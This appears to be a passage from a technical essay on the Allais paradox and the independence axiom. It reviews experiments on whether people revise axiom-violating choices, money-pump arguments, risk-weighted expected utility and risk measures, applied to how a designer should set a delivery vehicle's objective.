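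Savage reasoned that he could ignore tickets 12 to 100, where the two lotteries in each pair pay the same. Both choices were then between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. He preferred the certain sum, so he kept A and switched from D to C. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he wrote that he had "corrected an error".

The table does not show which choice to correct. Someone who prefers the 10 in 11 chance would keep D and switch from A to B, and would be just as consistent as Savage. An operator who takes the slow route when the trip is certain and the fast route when a storm is likely could also resolve the conflict by taking the fast route both times.

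The table also assumes that A and B depend on the same draw, which Allais left open by giving only probabilities. Savage's theory, which *On rereading Savage* (2021) calls a culmination of the subjective theory of probability, concerns events such as the draw of a particular ticket. Mongin objects that translating the problem into events changes the meaning of the independence axiom, and finds that early researchers often overlooked the difference. In many practical decisions, though, the same event does affect both options. For example, a storm that closes the roads cancels the trip whichever route the operator has planned.

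### The first experiments on reflection

MacCrimmon (1968) was the first to study systematically what people do when they reconsider such choices. As Mongin describes the experiment, business people chose between lotteries presented as simplified financial decisions. They then read two answers, supposedly from earlier participants. One defended choosing B and D with an argument for independence, and the other defended A and D by appealing to the value of certainty. The participants wrote down which answer they preferred and why, then repeated the process twice with small changes. In interviews at the end, they moved towards independence.

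But the interviewer may have pushed them, since a participant can easily hear an explanation of an axiom as advice to follow it. MacCrimmon also did not report how many of those who changed their minds ended with choices that matched their reasons.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) replaced the interview with another round of choices and went back to stating only probabilities. After reading the arguments, 17 of their 29 participants made the Allais choices. In a second experiment, new participants rated the arguments before choosing. Their ratings tended to favour Allais, but their choices clearly conformed to expected utility. Slovic and Tversky drew no overall conclusion.

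The sample was tiny and the prizes were imaginary. However, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that two recent studies using modern methods support the first result. Participants in those studies often kept choices that violated an axiom, even after reading arguments against those choices.

### Asking people to endorse the axiom first

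An argument about one pair of lotteries doesn't reveal whether a person accepts the axiom in general. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore asked people about the axioms before showing them any lotteries to choose between. Their laboratory experiment had 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, and three stages:

1. Subjects saw general rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether the experimenters should apply it on their behalf or let them choose for themselves. Six rules were standard axioms, including independence and transitivity. Six more were the opposites of those axioms, and another six were meaningless.
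2. Subjects made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because they were likely to produce violations.
3. Whenever a subject's choices broke a rule that the subject had selected, a screen showed the two side by side. The subject could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Any decision from any stage could determine a subject's payment, so subjects had an incentive to select only rules they wanted to follow. About 85% of subjects selected each standard axiom, while about 10% selected the opposites. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%.

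Selecting an axiom did not make people more likely to obey it. Three-quarters of those who selected independence later violated it at least once. The table shows how people responded after violating an axiom they had selected. Its percentages don't add up to 100% because it omits other responses, such as changing a choice but still violating the axiom.

| Rule | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
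|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

The results across the six axioms support Savage's view that many violations are errors, but the evidence for independence is much weaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran the online version with 500 people to study independence in more detail, and participants revised their choices to fit the opposite of independence as often as to fit independence itself. Some of the revisions may therefore reflect a willingness to follow whatever rule is on the screen.

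The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of cases and dropped it in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for those with above-average scores. This is only a correlation, but it gives a designer reason not to assume that changing choices to fit an axiom is the more thoughtful response.

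### Criticisms and a replication

Critics argue that the design favours the axioms. Standard axioms may look more attractive next to absurd opposite rules, and participants were shown no reason why a sensible person might break them. Herweg and colleagues also point out that only people who had selected an axiom and then violated it could revise their choices, so the revision figures leave out anyone who rejected the axiom from the start and broke it deliberately. However, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite rules to detect people who would agree to anything, and found few of them in the laboratory.

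Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reproduced the published results from the original data and then tested each axiom separately, using methods that allow for repeated answers from the same person. People corrected violations of a standard axiom significantly more often than violations of its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second requires that a person who picks one lottery out of three still picks it when one of the other two is removed. It is different from the independence axiom, which is the one that Allais choices violate.

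Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 new participants, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants selected this axiom more often than its opposite (78% versus 51%). On average, those who had selected and violated the axiom corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite. In the original laboratory experiment, these correction rates were 71% and 17%. The replication confirms that people treat some violations of this axiom as mistakes, although far fewer than the first experiment suggested. It provides no new evidence about Allais choices.

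Bayle and colleagues conclude that violations of the independence axiom look more like a rejection of the axiom than a mistake. But they also suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of complicated axioms, even when given an explanation. A low rate of revision fits both accounts, but a designer would respond to them differently. If an operator rejects independence, the objective may need to reflect that preference, whereas an operator who hasn't followed the explanation needs a clearer one.

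### When people have a reason to break the axiom

Herweg and colleagues changed the design to meet the criticisms. They left out the opposite and meaningless rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let people revisit every choice, whether or not it conflicted with an axiom. Their main results come from 237 participants in Bonn, who decided on transitivity and three other axioms:

- First-order stochastic dominance: prefer a lottery that gives at least as high a chance of reaching every amount of money, and a higher chance of reaching some amount.
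- Consistency: treat two lotteries with the same probabilities of the same prizes as equivalent.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share an outcome with the same probability, replacing that outcome with another in both should not change the preference.

In some of the problems, the wish to avoid regret gave people a reason to break an axiom. In the example below, each column represents an event that determines the outcome of both lotteries.

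| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| L2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30, but L1 has a 42% chance of €9 and L2 only 38%, so L1 is better on the probabilities alone. In the last column, however, a person who chose L1 gets nothing and sees that L2 would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret may choose L2.

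Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. Of the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional. Among the almost half of participants they could classify, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% (about 23% of all participants) intentionally broke at least one.

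None of these figures is specific to Allais choices. Branch independence is the closest of the axioms, because changing a shared outcome also turns the choice between A and B into the choice between C and D. But the overall figures combine it with three other axioms. Regret also doesn't explain the Allais choices when the same draw decides both lotteries in a pair. In Savage's table, A differs from B on tickets 1 to 11 exactly as C differs from D, so the possible regrets are the same in both pairs.

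The results for branch independence also depend heavily on the experiment's design. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 82% of subjects selected the axiom. When they then violated it, they changed their choices to fit it in 55% of cases, although there were only 22 violations. In the Bonn experiment, 40% selected it, and 91% of the clearly classifiable violations were intentional. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who had not selected the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share that was intentional fell to 63%.

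The new classification may instead count too many violations as intentional. A person who declines an axiom, violates it and then changes nothing counts as an intentional violator. But they may have declined the axiom only because they prefer to make their own choices, and they may have changed nothing because they were tired. A violation counts as a mistake only if the person actively revises a choice. On tiredness, Herweg and colleagues reply that in 29% of the intentional cases the person changed their mind about the axiom during the revision stage, compared with 3% of the mistakes. The worry remains for the other 70% or so of intentional cases, in which the person never changed their view of the axiom.

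### Revising gambles about retirement

Another approach is to break the independence axiom into steps that people can follow. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices that would determine their spending in retirement. They replaced the axiom with six simpler conditions and used only probabilities of 50% and 25%. One condition required the same answer whether a gamble appeared in two stages or as a single list of final probabilities.

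When two choices conflicted, the students saw both on one screen and said whether it made sense to answer the two questions the same way or differently. They could then change either choice, both or neither. About half of the screens showed choices that already agreed, to check whether the question itself prompted changes.

The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs but only 1.9% of the pairs that agreed. Reflection reduced the rate of inconsistent choices from 22.4% to 8.4% by the end of the second session, but Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in average risk aversion.

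This is better evidence for Savage's view than the online results on independence, because the students could easily see the conflicts they were responding to. They did not become more consistent on one of the six conditions, which concerns judging an outcome against what might have happened instead. That resembles the explanation of the Allais choices as a response to missing a likely prize, so the axiom may be easiest to accept where it has least to do with disappointment. The stakes were imaginary, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that pointing out an inconsistency may put some pressure on people to remove it.

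### Other ways to detect a mistake

A designer might hope to identify mistakes without asking anyone to revise a choice. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three ways of doing this in experiments with more than 4,000 subjects. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but a perfect ability to work out the best option, would choose differently. For the common ratio effect, the three methods disagree:

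| Method | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Check whether people misunderstood the problem | No reason to treat the effect as a mistake |
| Ask how confident people are in their choice | People who do not show the effect may be mistaken |
| See whether the same pattern appears in similar tasks without risk, where it is objectively wrong | The effect is a mistake |

Bernheim and colleagues found problems with all three. Checks for misunderstanding missed many objectively wrong choices in the risk-free tasks. People often reported low confidence because they were unsure the gamble would pay off or liked both options about equally, not because they thought they had chosen badly. Some people mistakenly thought the risk-free tasks involved risk. Among people who understood the tasks, the common ratio effect remained strong when there was risk and became much weaker when there was none. This weakens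 the case for calling the effect a mistake, but it does not prove that the choices are considered preferences. Bernheim and colleagues stress that passing such a test shows only that a choice lacks the particular fault being tested for.

### A procedure for eliciting choices

No test reliably separates considered preferences from mistakes, so a designer should record how an operator's choices change as well as where they end up. For the vehicle, the procedure could work as follows:

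1. Ask the operator to choose a route for a trip that will certainly go ahead. Later, among other questions, ask for a choice when there is an even chance that a storm will cancel the trip.
2. Check that the operator knows the crash probability and understands that the storm would cancel the trip on either route.
3. If the choices conflict, show them together with a table of 200 equally likely tickets. On ticket 1 the fast route crashes, on tickets 2 to 100 it arrives safely, and on tickets 101 to 200 the storm cancels the trip. The slow route arrives safely on tickets 1 to 100.
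4. Give an argument for each side. One is that the storm makes no difference to which route is better if the trip goes ahead. The other is that the slow route guarantees a safe delivery only when the trip is certain, and that this guarantee may be worth paying for.
5. Let the operator change either choice, both or neither, and ask for a reason. Do the same for some pairs of choices that already agree, to see how often the operator changes an answer just because someone asks.
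6. Record the original choices, the revised choices, the reasons and the format. Repeat the questions a few weeks later.

Each session should be short. One version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment charged subjects $1 to choose for themselves, which produced more conflicts to review. Subjects left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

If the operator settles on the same route both times, a utility function can represent the two choices. The designer must note which route it is, because the slow route implies a crash penalty above the break-even figure of 2,900 and the fast route implies one below it. An operator who settles on the fast route has accepted a 1% chance of a crash on every trip that goes ahead, so the designer should confirm that answer before using it.

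If the operator understands the table, keeps the conflicting choices and gives the same reasons weeks later, the designer has evidence of a considered preference that expected utility cannot represent, so no crash penalty will reproduce the choices. Whether a safety-critical system should act on that preference is a separate question. If the answers keep changing, there is no settled preference to copy. Whoever is responsible for the vehicle should set the acceptable crash risk explicitly, so that the designer does not have to infer it from unstable choices.

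## Whether an objective may rationally break independence

An operator who understands that their Allais choices conflict with the independence axiom, keeps both choices and gives the same reasons weeks later could still be irrational. The main argument for calling this irrational concerns decisions made in stages. Its defenders say that anyone who breaks the axiom will sometimes abandon a plan halfway through, or pay for something they could have kept for free. A planning system that breaks the axiom will also face decisions made in stages, so its designer has to choose how it should handle them, whether or not breaking the axiom is irrational.

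### The Allais problem in two stages

The result of the lottery in Savage's 100-ticket table can be revealed in two steps. An announcer first says whether the winning ticket is between 12 and 100. If it is, the game ends, paying $1 million in the first version and nothing in the second. If it isn't, the person chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on ticket 1. Thoma uses a decision tree of this kind, adapted from Machina, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018).

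In the first version, planning to take the sure million amounts to choosing lottery A, and planning to gamble amounts to choosing B. In the second, the same plans amount to choosing C and D. Someone with Allais preferences therefore plans to take the sure million in the first version and to gamble in the second. Once the announcer has ruled out tickets 12 to 100, both versions offer the same options with the same chances. A person who looks only at what can still happen will then make the same choice in both, and so depart from one of the plans.

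The vehicle's operator can end up in the same position. Suppose the operator plans to take the fast route because a storm will probably cancel the trip, and then the storm passes. The operator now faces the same choice as on any clear day, when they prefer the slow route, so they change the plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Allais Paradox* (2008) illustrates how a trader can profit from such changes. If a hundred-sided die shows 34 or less, a player gets either $24,000 for certain or a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000, depending on the position of a switch. The switch starts at the certain $24,000. Before the roll, a player with Allais preferences pays a penny to move it to the gamble. If the die then shows 34 or less, the player pays another penny to move it back. The player has now spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. Philosophers call someone who can be exploited this way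 a money pump.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond generalized this reasoning in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). He showed that independence follows from two conditions on choices made in stages. People must carry out the plans they made at the start, and at each point they must consider only what can still happen.

A short version of the proof starts with someone who prefers lottery X to lottery Y. With probability $p$, they get to choose between X and Y, and otherwise they get Z. If the choice arises, Z is no longer possible, so a person who considers only what can still happen chooses X. If they also carry out their plans, they must have planned to choose X. Planning to choose X means choosing a mixture of X and Z over the same mixture of Y and Z. The argument works for any $p$ and any Z, so the person's preferences must satisfy independence.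 If their preferences also satisfy the continuity axiom, they must maximise expected utility.

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) points out a strong implication of Hammond's principle, that the structure of the decision tree cannot matter. Under the principle, choosing in stages must lead to the same result as choosing once at the start.

The theorem does not show that independence is the only protection against traders. *On The Independence Axiom* points out that the two conditions together imply independence, so a person who rejects independence has to give up one of them. Critics of the axiom disagree about which.

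### Looking ahead

The simplest answer to the two-cent trade, from a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, is that players who know they will pay to move the switch back have no reason to pay to move it in the first place. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. The person works backward from the end of the decision tree, predicting what they will want at each point, and makes only plans that they will carry out.

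This approach has a drawback. In the second version of the ticket game, a person who would take the sure million after the announcement cannot count on getting D, even though they want D at the start. They have to settle for C, and they would pay to avoid that.

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson, 2020) turns this willingness to pay into a money pump that works on people who look ahead. Suppose the person holds D, and a trader will offer to swap it for a sure million if the announcer rules out tickets 12 to 100. The person knows they would accept, which would turn D into C, so if the trader offers to cancel the swap in advance for $100, they pay. They still hold D and are $100 poorer whichever ticket wins, although they could have kept D for free by refusing every offer.

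This pump works only on people who prefer the sure million to a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, but Gustafsson has another argument that covers everyone with Allais preferences, including those who don't. A fair coin decides which lottery the person starts with. On heads they hold B and can swap it for A, and on tails they hold C and can swap it for D. Each swap costs $100, and someone with Allais preferences pays it in both cases.

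| | Refuses both swaps | Accepts both swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of $5 million | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of $1 million | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of $0 | 45% | 45% |
| Fee | none | $100 |

The swaps don't change the overall chances, so before the coin toss the person would rather refuse both. Gustafsson's later book, *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds a step for people who foresee this. Before the toss, the trader proposes to cancel the later offers for a smaller fee, and the person accepts to avoid paying the larger fee.

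The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld replies that these people do nothing irrational, because what they will want later makes the better course unavailable and they choose the best one left. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that paying the fee may be the best choice at that point, but finds fault with the preferences themselves, since they are the only reason the better course is unavailable.

Gustafsson's argument assumes that a person with a definite preference would pay some small amount to satisfy it, and that everyone prefers better outcomes when the probabilities are the same. Most defenders of Allais choices accept both. A designer has more reason to question the assumption that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would lead to trouble in even one possible situation. A delivery vehicle may never meet a trader who would exploit its preferences, but it will receive weather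 forecasts, and those alone can make it change its plans. If it books a slot on the fast route whenever a storm looks likely, and pays a cancellation charge whenever the sky clears, it will lose money even if no one tries to exploit it.

### Keeping to the plan

McClennen's alternative is resolute choice, in which a person evaluates whole plans at the start, picks the best one and carries it out, even if they would choose differently on reaching a later point without a plan. In the second version of the ticket game, a resolute person gambles after the announcement, as planned, and ends up with D. The trader can't profit because the person refuses the later swap.

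The drawback is that some choices look wrong when the time comes to make them. A resolute operator who planned to use the fast route because a storm might cancel the trip still uses it after the threat has passed, even though the same operator would refuse its 1% chance of a crash on any other clear day. If the vehicle crashes, the operator can only explain the choice by saying that a storm might have cancelled the trip.

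*Money-Pump Arguments* rejects six versions of resolute choice. In one, the person acts against their preference at the time, which the book considers irrational because preferences should already reflect everything the person cares about. In another, making the plan changes the person's preferences, so they escape the pump only by giving up the preferences that exposed them to it. A person might instead care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, but the book compares this to letting a sunk cost affect a decision.

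These objections rely on the principle that only the parts of the decision tree a person can still reach affect what it is rational to do. McClennen rejects this principle, so the objections are unlikely to convince someone who already accepts resolute choice. They do show that such a person needs a reason to keep to the plan once the circumstances that favoured it have gone.

Designers can avoid the psychological puzzle by building a system that cannot depart from its plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that such a lock is an extra option, which may be unavailable or have disadvantages. For a vehicle, much of the disadvantage comes from events that nobody foresaw. A plan can specify what to do if the storm passes, but it can't cover these events, and a locked system can't reconsider when they happen.

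### Counting risks that have passed

Machina rejected the condition that only future possibilities matter. He argued that a person whose preferences break independence has no reason to ignore the risks they have already run. They should judge the remaining options as parts of the original lottery, including the branches that did not happen. A person who preferred D at the start therefore still prefers the gamble after the announcement, and carries out the plan without acting against their preference.

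Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She is equally happy to give it to either child but prefers to toss a coin, because that is fairer. The daughter wins the toss. The son then points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance, and few people would call her inconsistent.

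The example is persuasive because the toss made the result fair, and fairness depends on how the result came about. It is less clear that a vehicle should be more willing to risk a crash because a forecast storm did not arrive. Machina's approach also requires a record of past risks and a decision about where that record begins. Two identical vehicles on the same clear road could take different routes because one had received a forecast of bad weather that morning. If the record went back further, last month's forecasts could also affect the route.

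*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that the case for independence fails whichever of these replies is best. Rationality here means pursuing one's own ends effectively, so what counts as rational depends on what those ends include. If a person cares about lotteries for their own sake, then choosing the lottery they prefer at each point serves their ends, even if they abandon a plan. If they care only about the final outcomes, a certain loss does defeat their ends. But then they give up nothing they ultimately value by keeping to the plan, so they can avoid the loss without adopting independence.

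This answers the charge of irrationality well, but a practical problem remains. The designer of a system that breaks independence still has to make it change its plans, keep to them when its current evaluation favours something else, or remember risks that have passed. Thoma accepts that satisfying independence is one good way for people who care only about outcomes to avoid certain losses. It is also the simplest way for a designer, since the system can then replan at any time without contradicting its earlier plan.

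### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Someone who rejects independence needs another rule for ranking lotteries. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak proposes one and defends it as rational. The earlier example of Samuelson's bet used a simple case of this rule, in which the agent squares a probability. The full rule uses a utility function $u$, a probability for each outcome and a risk function $r$.

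To apply it, list the outcomes from worst, $x_1$, to best, $x_n$. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get or exceed. Then add each step up in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that far:

$$REU=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\bigl(P(\text{at least }x_i)\bigr)\,\bigl[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\bigr]$$

The risk function never decreases and satisfies $r(0)=0$ and $r(1)=1$. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r$ is 0 for every probability below 1, only the worst outcome counts, as in traditional worst-case engineering. A function that bends upward, such as $r(p)=p^2$, lies between the two, giving bad outcomes extra weight while still counting the better ones.

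The formula belongs to the rank-dependent family that John Quiggin and other economists developed in the 1980s. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on the probability of a strictly better outcome. With $r(p)=p^2$, a crash with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of $1-0.99^2=0.0199$, almost twice its probability. The fast route is then worth about 58 and the slow route 70, so the agent takes the slow route even though its utility function is linear.

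For the Allais problem, suppose that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| Lottery | Calculation with $r(p)=p^2$ | Value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10² × 2 | 0.0200 | 0.20 |

Lottery B, for example, has a 99% chance of paying at least $1 million and a 10% chance of paying $5 million. Going from nothing to $1 million adds 1 to utility, and so does going from $1 million to $5 million. The agent chooses A and D, as many people do, while an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities chooses B and D.

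Buchak also gives a condition that any risk function must meet to allow both Allais choices:

$$r(0.11)-r(0.10)<1-r(0.99)$$

In other words, raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% must count for more than raising it from 10% to 11%. This is a precise version of Allais's claim that certainty has a value of its own. With $r(p)=p^2$, the first increase adds 0.0199 to $r$ and the second adds 0.0021.

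The same risk function cannot reproduce the common ratio effect, whatever the utilities. If $r(p)=p^k$ with $k>0$, choosing E over F requires $u(3000)>0.8^k\,u(4000)$, with $u(0)=0$. Choosing H over G requires $0.2^k\,u(4000)>0.25^k\,u(3000)$, and dividing both sides by $0.25^k$ gives the opposite inequality. This is why the objective with squared probabilities in the earlier test did not reverse in the second problem. A designer who wants both effects needs a risk function that is not a power of $p$.

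When the outcomes include a disaster, the rule can even switch the vehicle's choice in the wrong direction. Suppose the fast route's crash probability is 0.3% instead of 1%, and utility equals the return. With $r(p)=p^2$, the fast route is worth about 87 when the trip is certain to go ahead, so the vehicle takes it over the slow route, which is worth 70. If there is a 90% chance that a storm will cancel the trip, the fast route is worth about −0.2 and the slow route 0.7, so the vehicle takes the slow one. An operator with Allais preferences would switch from the slow route to the fast one.

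The cases differ because the extra 89% chance in the Allais problem goes to the worst outcome, whereas a cancelled trip is better than a crash. Squaring turns a 10% chance of arriving into a weight of 1%, but it nearly doubles the weight on the small chance of a crash.

### Who decides how much the worst case counts

Buchak's argument for the theory builds on the complaint that a curved utility function doesn't separate how much outcomes matter to a person from how much that person dislikes leaving them to chance. Bob, for example, values a second $50 as much as the first, but would rather have $50 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing.

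In Buchak's view, an agent who knows how good each outcome is and how likely each action is to bring it about must still decide how far a guarantee of something moderately good makes up for losing a chance of something better. Expected utility theory requires everyone to settle this by averaging the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Buchak thinks rational people can settle it in different ways, just as they can want different things.

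The argument shows that utilities and probabilities don't by themselves determine how an agent should combine them. The arguments about choices in stages may still rule out some ways of combining them as irrational. The argument is most convincing when agents bear their own risks. Bob can decide how much his worst case should count, but a vehicle's operator who sets $r$ also decides how much a crash counts for pedestrians, who may disagree.

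The philosopher R. A. Briggs objects that agents who follow the theory can choose a strategy that does worse than an available alternative in every possible state of the world. The ticket game above shows how this problem starts. In the first version, the agent prefers A, worth 1. But once the announcer rules out tickets 12 to 100, the 10 in 11 chance of $5 million is worth $(10/11)^2\times2\approx1.65$, while the sure million is worth 1. The agent therefore gambles and ends up with B, worth 0.9901. An agent who foresees this would give up almost 0.01 units of utility to avoid hearing the announcement, even though it is free and true. A safety engineer should worry about any objective that can make a system give up utility to avoid learning something true.

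Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise a different problem. Buchak's summary of it in *Replies to Commentators* is that money is itself a gamble over the things it may lead to, and that taking this into account makes it difficult for the theory to produce the Allais choices. For example, suppose that, whichever prize the person wins, luck in the rest of life is equally likely to add 1 to their final utility or subtract 1. With the same risk function, A is worth 0.50 and B 0.54, while C is worth −0.44 and D −0.39. The agent now chooses B and D, so the Allais pattern disappears.

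The result therefore depends on where the description of an outcome stops. For the vehicle, a designer could treat a safe arrival as a fixed return of 100 or include what may happen afterwards, such as a customer rejecting the delivery. Replacing an uncertain return with its average utility makes no difference under expected utility but can change the choice under Buchak's theory, so a designer who uses her theory has to justify where the description ends.

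### Describing outcomes more finely

Other philosophers keep expected utility but change what counts as an outcome. Winning nothing may be worse for someone who turned down a certain million than for someone who would probably have won nothing anyway. If so, lottery B includes the outcome "nothing, when a million was certain", while lottery D includes plain "nothing". These outcomes have different utilities, so the algebra that produced the contradiction no longer applies.

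With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, and $-n$ for "nothing, when a million was certain", the expected utility of B is $1.09-0.01n$. The person prefers A once $n$ is above 9, which means the disappointment must be more than nine times as bad as a million dollars is good. The person still prefers D to C. But if the utility of $5 million is only 1.2, an $n$ just above 1 is enough. Whether the explanation is plausible therefore depends on how much the person values the larger prize.

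Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson defend the related idea that the value of an outcome can depend on what might have happened instead. On their account, people who care about such possibilities can still be maximising a consistent measure of value.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, formalize this idea with a utility function that depends on both the chosen option's result and what the other options would have produced. A physician could use such a function to treat causing a death with a new drug as worse than failing to prevent one with the standard treatment. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when outcomes include these counterfactual results,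 even though the same choices break independence when outcomes include only the results that occur.

For the common ratio problem, they use a formula that adds regret or rejoicing to the prize:

$$\tilde u = y+1-e^{-\lambda (y-y')}$$

Here $y$ is the prize from the chosen lottery, $y'$ is what the other lottery would have paid, and a larger $\lambda$ makes regret stronger. If separate draws decide the two lotteries, the formula produces the usual choices of E and H when $\lambda$ is 0.003. But at that value H scores about −820, while never being offered any prize scores 0, so the person would rather not have the free choice. When $\lambda$ is 0.0025, the choices are the same but H scores about 439. A designer who fits such a function to choices should therefore also check how it scores having the options compared with not having them.

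Another problem with the approach is that it can produce cyclic preferences. If utility is 1 when the chosen lottery beats the alternative and 0 otherwise, then a lottery with equally likely prizes of 2, 4 and 9 beats one with prizes of 1, 6 and 8, which beats one with 3, 5 and 7, which in turn beats the first. Each wins with a probability of 5/9. Koch and colleagues show that the fuller descriptions formally remove this cycle, because each comparison takes place in a different situation, but the choices of a person comparing pairs of lotteries would still form a cycle. The approach also raises a problem of evidence. A patient receives only one treatment, so we cannot directly observe how often the drug kills someone whom the standard treatment would have saved. Koch and colleagues avoid this by restricting the utility function to a sum of separate terms, one for each option's result.

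Critics object that redescription makes expected utility theory empty, because if any difference between two situations can make their outcomes different, no choices can conflict with the theory. *Money-Pump Arguments* raises this objection and answers it with the restriction that two outcomes count as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. But the book then argues that it is irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake. Bradley and Stefánsson disagree, so the restriction shifts the dispute to what people may reasonably care about.

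Redescription may also misrepresent the person. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* points out that we can imagine someone who cares only about the money in each outcome and still makes the Allais choices. If we tell this person that they must have been avoiding disappointment, we save the theory by ignoring what they say.

A designer can make the theory testable by defining the new outcome in advance and checking it against other choices. No single crash penalty can represent an operator who takes the slow route when the trip is certain and the fast route when a storm is likely, but two penalties can. An ordinary crash still scores −2,000, but a crash scores another $K$ points lower if the slow route would have guaranteed a safe delivery. When the trip is certain, the fast route is now worth $79-0.01K$, which is less than the slow route's 70 if $K$ is above 900. When a storm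 may cancel the trip, the slow route guarantees nothing, so the extra penalty doesn't apply and the fast route wins. The extra penalty explains the operator's choices only if the same $K$ also fits choices at other crash probabilities.

The designer also has to say when the guarantee counts. If it counts at departure, the extra penalty applies as soon as the storm has passed, and the vehicle changes its plan as the Allais chooser does. If it counts when the operator makes the plan, the vehicle keeps to the fast route on a clear road because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong. The operator must explain why a crash is worse when a safe delivery was guaranteed, even though the injuries are the same. One possible answer is that the operator is more to blame for a crash after passing up a safe option. If so, the extra penalty measures blame, and the designer should record it separately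 from the harm to the people in the crash.

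## Choosing a measure of risk

A designer can make a system cautious without making it choose as people do in the Allais problems. Some common risk measures never produce the Allais choices, however heavily they penalise danger, and others produce them only at certain settings. The designer has to decide which features of the return distribution count as dangerous, and separately check whether the chosen measure satisfies the independence axiom.

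### The candidates

Each formula below turns the random return $Z$ of a policy into a score, and a higher score is better. Papers in finance and control engineering often work with costs instead, which reverses the signs.

The simplest measures subtract a penalty for spread from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}[Z]-k\,\sigma(Z)$$

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is its square root. The fast route has a variance of 43,659 and a standard deviation of about 209, so the slow route scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.0002 or $k$ exceeds about 0.043. The standard deviation has the same units as the return, so $k$ stays the same if the designer switches from dollars to cents, but the variance weight $\lambda$ has to change.

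The entropic risk measure is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility:

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha Z}\right]$$

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) states that the entropic risk measure approaches the mean as $\alpha$ approaches zero and the worst possible return as $\alpha$ grows. For small risks, the measure is close to the mean minus $\alpha/2$ times the variance, but a crash is too large a risk for this approximation to be accurate. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the approximation gives the fast route a score of 57, but the true score is 31, because the exponential function penalises a very large loss more than the variance does.

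Value at risk, or VaR, is the return at a chosen low percentile $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(Z)=\min\{z:P(Z\le z)\ge\tau\}$$

The fast route's 5% VaR is 100. The vehicle crashes on only 1% of trips, so the return at the fifth percentile is still the return from a safe arrival. The VaR would be 100 even if the penalty for a crash were two million points.

A limit on the probability of harm is closely related. The planner maximises the mean return among policies that satisfy

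$$P(\text{harm})\le\delta$$

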